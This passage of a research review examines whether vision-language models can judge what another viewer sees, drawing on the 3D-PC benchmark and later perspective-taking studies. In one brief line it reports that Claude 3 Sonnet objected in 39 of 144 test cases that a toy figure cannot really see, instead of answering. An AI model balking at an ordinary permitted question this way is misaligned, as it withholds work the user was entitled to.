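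The 3D-PC cannot show whether DNNs fail at perspective taking because they lack feedback. Linsley and colleagues chose Level 1 because researchers think it relies on feedforward processing, a single pass from early visual areas to later ones with no signals coming back. This is also the kind of processing in which DNNs most resemble people. If Level 1 does rely on feedforward processing, a network without feedback should be able to do the task, and its failure must have some other cause.

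There are reasons to doubt the assumption. Michelon and Zacks, whom the group cites for it, found that visibility judgements took longer when the object was farther from the doll. That looks more like a process that moves along the line of sight than a single feedforward pass. Participants in the 3D-PC also saw each picture for three seconds, which gave them plenty of time to use feedback, move their eyes and check their first impression. In his August lecture, Serre explained that researchers isolate feedforward processing by flashing pictures and demanding fast answers, which captures roughly the first 100 to 150 milliseconds of vision. The group could flash the 3D-PC pictures to see whether people still succeed, and could train networks with and without feedback on identical data.

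In the 2025 review, Linsley and colleagues suggest that training and architecture may be less distinct than they seem, because an ordinary network with the right data and objective might learn the strategies that feedback supports. They find this harder to imagine for other features of the brain, such as the orderly layout of neurons across its surface.

### Hoped-for uses and risks

Linsley and colleagues hope the 3D-PC benchmark will lead to AI assistants that anticipate what people need and move around them safely. They also want better models of how the brain perceives three-dimensional space. Both aims would take much more than a high score on the benchmark, which the authors call only "one small step" towards human-level reasoning about the three-dimensional world. An assistant would have to follow moving people whose view changes from moment to moment, and a model of the brain would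 have to reach its answers the way people do.

The authors also warn that better perspective taking could serve military purposes or excessive surveillance. They don't describe a particular case, but one risk is that a machine that knows what a person sees can also tell where they aren't looking.

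## Do later studies find the same gap?

The three VLMs tested on the 3D-PC date from early 2024 and scored at about chance on VPT-basic. Many stronger models have appeared since, but nobody seems to have published a 3D-PC score for any model released in 2026. The newer evidence comes from other tests, most of which had no human participants. The best recent models can usually work out what another viewer can see in a simple scene, but they are less reliable at working out how the scene looks to that viewer, and at acting on the answer.

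### Judging what a viewer can see

For *Beyond Recognition*, Gracjan Góral and colleagues photographed 144 arrangements of one toy figure and one object on a plain surface. They varied where the object stood, whether the figure faced it, and the camera's height. They asked seven questions about each picture. The easiest were about how many objects the picture showed, and a harder one was about which way the figure faced. The last two were about whether the figure could see the object (Level 1) and where the object was from the figure's point of view (Level 2).

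GPT-4o did best of the nine models, answering every counting question and 87.5% of the visibility questions correctly. The other eight scored between 39% and 59% on visibility, where random guessing would score about 50%. Claude 3 Sonnet came last partly because in 39 of the 144 cases it objected that a toy figure cannot really see. No separate group of people took the test, but the three assistants who wrote the answer key agreed on more than 99% of the answers, so people probably find it easy.

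These pictures contain no obstacles, so the figure can see the object if it is facing that way. A model can therefore fail just by misreading the figure's pose. GPT-4 Turbo, one of the VLMs in the 3D-PC, correctly named the direction the figure was facing only 42% of the time and never answered north or west. It scored 49% on whether the figure could see the object.

In *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models*, Prunty, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem by drawing an arrow to show where the figure was looking. Their pictures show a room from above, with a figure and a number or letter on the floor. They tested four OpenAI models, including o3 and o4-mini, which reason at length before answering. On Level 1, o4-mini was right 98% or 99% of the time when the figure faced nearly the same way as the viewer or nearly the opposite way, but only 81% to 83% at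 angles in between. The stronger o3 scored 75% to 79% at every angle, and some of its errors were invalid answers. They did not test people, but they cite earlier work in which adults were highly accurate.

A study by Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026), *Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose*, is closer to the 3D-PC and again includes obstacles. It adapts the Director Task, in which a participant follows instructions from someone who cannot see everything the participant sees. The computer-drawn scenes show three or four numbered blocks on a table, an opaque partition, and a "director" on the far side. A block counts as hidden only if the partition crosses every line from the block to the director's eye. Six GPT models, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6, listed exactly the blocks visible to the director in 88% to 97% of replies. Two openly available models, Qwen3.8-27B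 and Muse Glimmer-30B, did so in 96% and 65%.

This is a clear advance on the VLMs of 2024, though the task is easier than VPT-basic. The director always stands opposite the model and the obstacle is always a partition, whereas in the 3D-PC the camera can point in many directions and the obstacles are everyday objects. Guo and colleagues also discarded scenes with a partly hidden block. A model might do well on their task by checking whether a block appears in front of the partition in the picture, and they had no counterpart to VPT-Strategy that would expose such a rule.

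### Working out how things look from elsewhere

Level 2 scores are lower. In *Beyond Recognition*, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 87.5% on visibility questions to 59% when it had to say where the object was from the figure's point of view. The other models scored between 20% and 40%.

In the rotating-figure task, Prunty and colleagues asked models which symbol the person would see, since a 6 looks like a 9 from the opposite side. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 82% when the two viewpoints nearly matched to 7% when they were nearly opposite, which suggests it mostly reported its own view. The reasoning models did better when the viewpoints nearly matched or were nearly opposite than at angles in between. For o4-mini, average accuracy at the four steps from nearly matching to nearly opposite was 45%, 28%, 32% and 57%.

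Prunty and colleagues suspect that the models follow a mirroring rule, swapping left and right and turning the symbol upside down whenever the person faces the viewer. This gives the right answer at 180 degrees but not at 90. People doing the same task take longer as the angle grows, which matches what Michelon and Zacks found for left-or-right judgements. The rule may even have hurt o4-mini when the viewpoints matched. It scored 45% there, although the models were good at naming symbols from their own viewpoint, so it may sometimes have inverted symbols that needed no inverting. When a question combined both skills, such as which symbol the person could see on their left, o3's score fell from 77% at small angles to 31% at the largest.

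Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models*, introduced a test called FlipSet. A card shows a string such as "81", a plush monkey sits on the other side, and the model must choose from four options what the monkey sees. For "81", the correct answer is "18". Guessing would give 25%, but 103 publicly available models averaged 9%. About three-quarters of all answers repeated the string as it appeared from the camera's viewpoint.

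Wang and colleagues then tested 24 of the models on the component skills separately. The models averaged 90% at recognising that the monkey's view differs and 26% at rotating a string with no monkey in the question, but only 10% on the full task. The group concludes that models have the component skills but cannot combine them. This is doubtful for most of the models, because 26% is barely better than guessing. A few could rotate strings some of the time. For example, Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 100% on recognising the difference, 50.5% on rotation and 33.9% on the full task. The group expected a model that combined the skills to score about 50.5% on the full task.

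Guessing could explain that shortfall. Suppose the model can really rotate 34% of the strings and picks at random among the four options for the rest. Its rotation score would be

0.34 + 0.66 × 0.25 = 0.505

If the model answers from the camera's view when rotation fails in the full task, instead of guessing, all of those answers are wrong and its predicted score is 34%, almost exactly its actual score. For InternVL2.5-38B, the group's other example, the same calculation predicts 35%, and it scored 31%. These models may have used what rotation ability they had in the full task, but scored lower because they answered from the camera's view when it failed, rather than guessing.

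The answer key also doesn't seem to match the scene. Wang and colleagues describe the card as upright, with the monkey facing its back, so the monkey would see a blank sheet or perhaps mirror-image letters showing through. But in the answer key, each string is upside down, as if the card lay flat between the monkey and the camera. If the photographs match the description, a confusing question may have caused some of the models' errors.

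FlipSet did not include the leading models of 2026. *LeRF* (Xiao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested some newer ones: Claude Sonnet 5 and two cheaper versions of GPT-5.6, Luna and Terra. On the OmniSpatial benchmark, these models correctly answered 80% to 84% of questions about the camera's viewpoint, 43% to 56% about the viewpoint of a person or object in the picture, and 46% to 53% about that of an imagined observer. Results varied between benchmarks. On another, GPT-5.6 Terra was right 77% of the time about where things lay relative to a person in a photograph.

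The strongest model with published results may do much better. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026) compared six leading models across 55 benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra matched people on two-dimensional spatial reasoning (96.0% against 95.8% for people) and came close on three-dimensional and multi-view reasoning (89.6% against 94.1%). The next-best model scored 77.2% on the three-dimensional questions. The paper pools several kinds of question and gives no separate score for perspective taking, so GPT-6 Astra could still be weak at it. But it does not have the general failure to reason about three-dimensional scenes that was plausible for the VLMs of 2024.

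### Acting on another viewpoint

A model that correctly reports what someone can see may still fail to use that information when following the person's instructions. In the Director Task used by Prunty and colleagues, o3 chose the right object in 97% of trials when no hidden object fitted the description, but in 37% when a hidden object also fitted it. The models showed similar patterns when the grid of objects was presented as text, so poor vision cannot be the whole explanation.

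*Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found a wide gap between reporting what a director could see and acting on it in nine leading models. On twelve scenes, the models averaged 71% when asked which blocks the director could see. When the director asked them to move, say, the largest block, they chose correctly only 12% of the time. Seven of the nine got every scene wrong, usually by choosing a block the director could not see. Gemini 3.0 Pro got every question right. When the researchers retested seven models with the partition removed, all seven passed, so the failures did not come from misunderstanding "largest".

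Zhang and colleagues take their human comparison from earlier studies. In one, adults reached for the hidden object in 24% of trials and young children in 52%. The nine models chose it in 78%. The tasks differed, so the comparison is only rough.

Two months later Guo and colleagues, three of whom had worked on that study, showed how much the prompt's wording matters. They told models that the director had said "move the largest block" and asked which block the model would move. The largest block was always hidden from the director. Sometimes they first asked which blocks the director could see, and sometimes they also stated that the director didn't know about the hidden blocks and wasn't referring to them. The table gives the percentage of replies that chose the hidden block.

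| Model | Request alone | After asking what the director sees | Same question, with the director's knowledge stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2.0 | 13.8 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.0 | 13.8 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.6 | 91.9 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.8 | 82.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 6.5 | 52.5 | 0.9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 37.3 | 78.3 | 7.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not tested | 0.3 | Not tested |

Asking about the director's view first made six of these models more likely to ignore it. Guo and colleagues think that after a model answers a question about the director, it interprets the next question as being about its own view. The written reasoning of Qwen3.8-27B, which they could read, supports this. In 318 of the 334 replies where the model chose the hidden block after the extra question, the reasoning included a statement that the director could not see that block. Changing the request to "Which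 number does the director want you to move?" also made the GPT models choose the hidden block less often, by 12 to 76 percentage points.

Zhang and colleagues and Guo and colleagues both tested GPT-5.5. In Zhang's study, it got none of the twelve scenes right when given only the request, but in Guo's it chose the correct block in 93% of replies. The earlier study ran the task without step-by-step reasoning, and the scenes, labels and wording also differed. A score of zero on one version is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the ability, as Firestone's distinction between performance and competence implies. The same caution applies to the VLMs in the 3D-PC, but not to the ordinary vision networks, which received no written instructions.

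With the clearer prompt, the six GPT models chose the correct block in 53% to 96% of replies. In most of the remaining errors, they chose the visible block with the largest number painted on it, which is a misreading of "largest" and not a perspective error.

### Converting the scene to the other viewpoint

If a VLM is good at questions about its own view, one remedy is to turn every question into that kind. Phillip Lee, Jihyeon Je and colleagues presented a method for doing this, Abstract Perspective Change (APC), at a computer vision conference in 2025. The VLM first picks out the relevant objects and the viewpoint the question asks about. Separate vision programs then estimate each object's 3D position and the direction the viewer faces. APC recalculates the positions relative to that viewer and gives them to the VLM as coordinates or a simple drawing, so that it can answer as if it were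 looking from there.

To illustrate the recalculation, suppose that, seen from above, the camera is at (0, 0) and points along the y-axis. A person at (2, 3) faces the camera's side of the room, in the direction (0, −1), and a ball is at (3, 1). The ball's offset from the person is (1, −2).

- Distance ahead of the person: (1, −2) · (0, −1) = 2
- Distance to the person's right: (1, −2) · (−1, 0) = −1

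The ball is two units ahead of the person and one unit to the left, although in the camera's picture it appears to the right of the person. These coordinates are enough to answer questions about direction, but to answer the 3D-PC's question, a program would also have to check whether anything stands between the person and the ball.

Lee and colleagues reported large gains from APC over the VLMs of the time. But when Xiao and colleagues added APC to the newer Qwen3.5 models, 11 of 14 scores fell. They were promoting a rival method, LeRF, which teaches the VLM to mark the other viewpoint itself. The model predicts four points in the picture: the viewer's position and the tips of three arrows pointing to the viewer's front, left and up. A simple program draws the arrows, and the model uses the marked picture to answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the larger of the two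 Qwen models.

| Question | Qwen3.5-9B | With APC | With LeRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the camera's viewpoint | 80.2 | 42.2 | 74.3 |
| From a person's or object's viewpoint | 47.1 | 27.7 | 54.0 |
| From an imagined observer's viewpoint | 44.6 | 30.1 | 55.7 |
| Where an object lies relative to a person | 65.5 | 37.5 | 74.2 |
| Which way something faces, relative to a person | 56.2 | 59.3 | 61.9 |

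APC depends on several outside programs, and an error in any of them can carry through to the answer. Xiao and colleagues also point out that APC assumes every question needs a change of viewpoint, which may be why it did badly on questions about the camera's own view. APC's original gains may have depended on starting with a weaker VLM.

LeRF's gains are moderate, and it made the model worse from the camera's viewpoint. The 11-point gain for imagined observers is also less reliable than it looks. Judging by the percentages, there were only 83 such questions, so the gain amounts to about nine more correct answers.

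Much of the improvement came from the training. Xiao and colleagues first taught the model to predict the arrows from pictures with known poses, then rewarded it for correct answers to perspective questions. Accuracy on all the OmniSpatial perspective questions rose from 52.8% to 58.0%. A version with the same training but no drawn arrows reached 57.2%, while one trained only with the rewards reached 54.3%. Learning which way things face seems to have helped even without the drawn arrows.

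### Training on several views

Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa changed the training more fundamentally. Their networks were given several pictures of a scene taken from different places and learned to estimate spatial facts such as where each camera was and how far away the surfaces were. The networks matched human accuracy at judging three-dimensional shape without any training on that task. The networks' errors and processing also helped to predict which problems people got wrong and how long people took.

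This supports Serre and his co-authors' suspicion that still images are a poor basis for three-dimensional perception. When a camera moves, near objects shift more than distant ones, and surfaces come into view or disappear behind others. Representing the scene's layout helps a network account for those changes, but is often unnecessary for naming objects in unrelated photographs. The comparison doesn't show how much the images alone matter, because the networks also had a different training objective. Serre's early experiment with video barely improved perspective taking, which suggests that the objective matters too.

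The shape task does not test perspective taking. It requires a network to recognise what stays the same about an object across views, but not to decide whether a post blocks a camera's line of sight to a ball. Training in depth estimation did not help Depth Anything and MiDaS on VPT-basic, so multi-view training may not help either. Researchers could test this directly by training linear probes on the multi-view networks with the 3D-PC's pictures, then checking whether any success carries over to VPT-Strategy.
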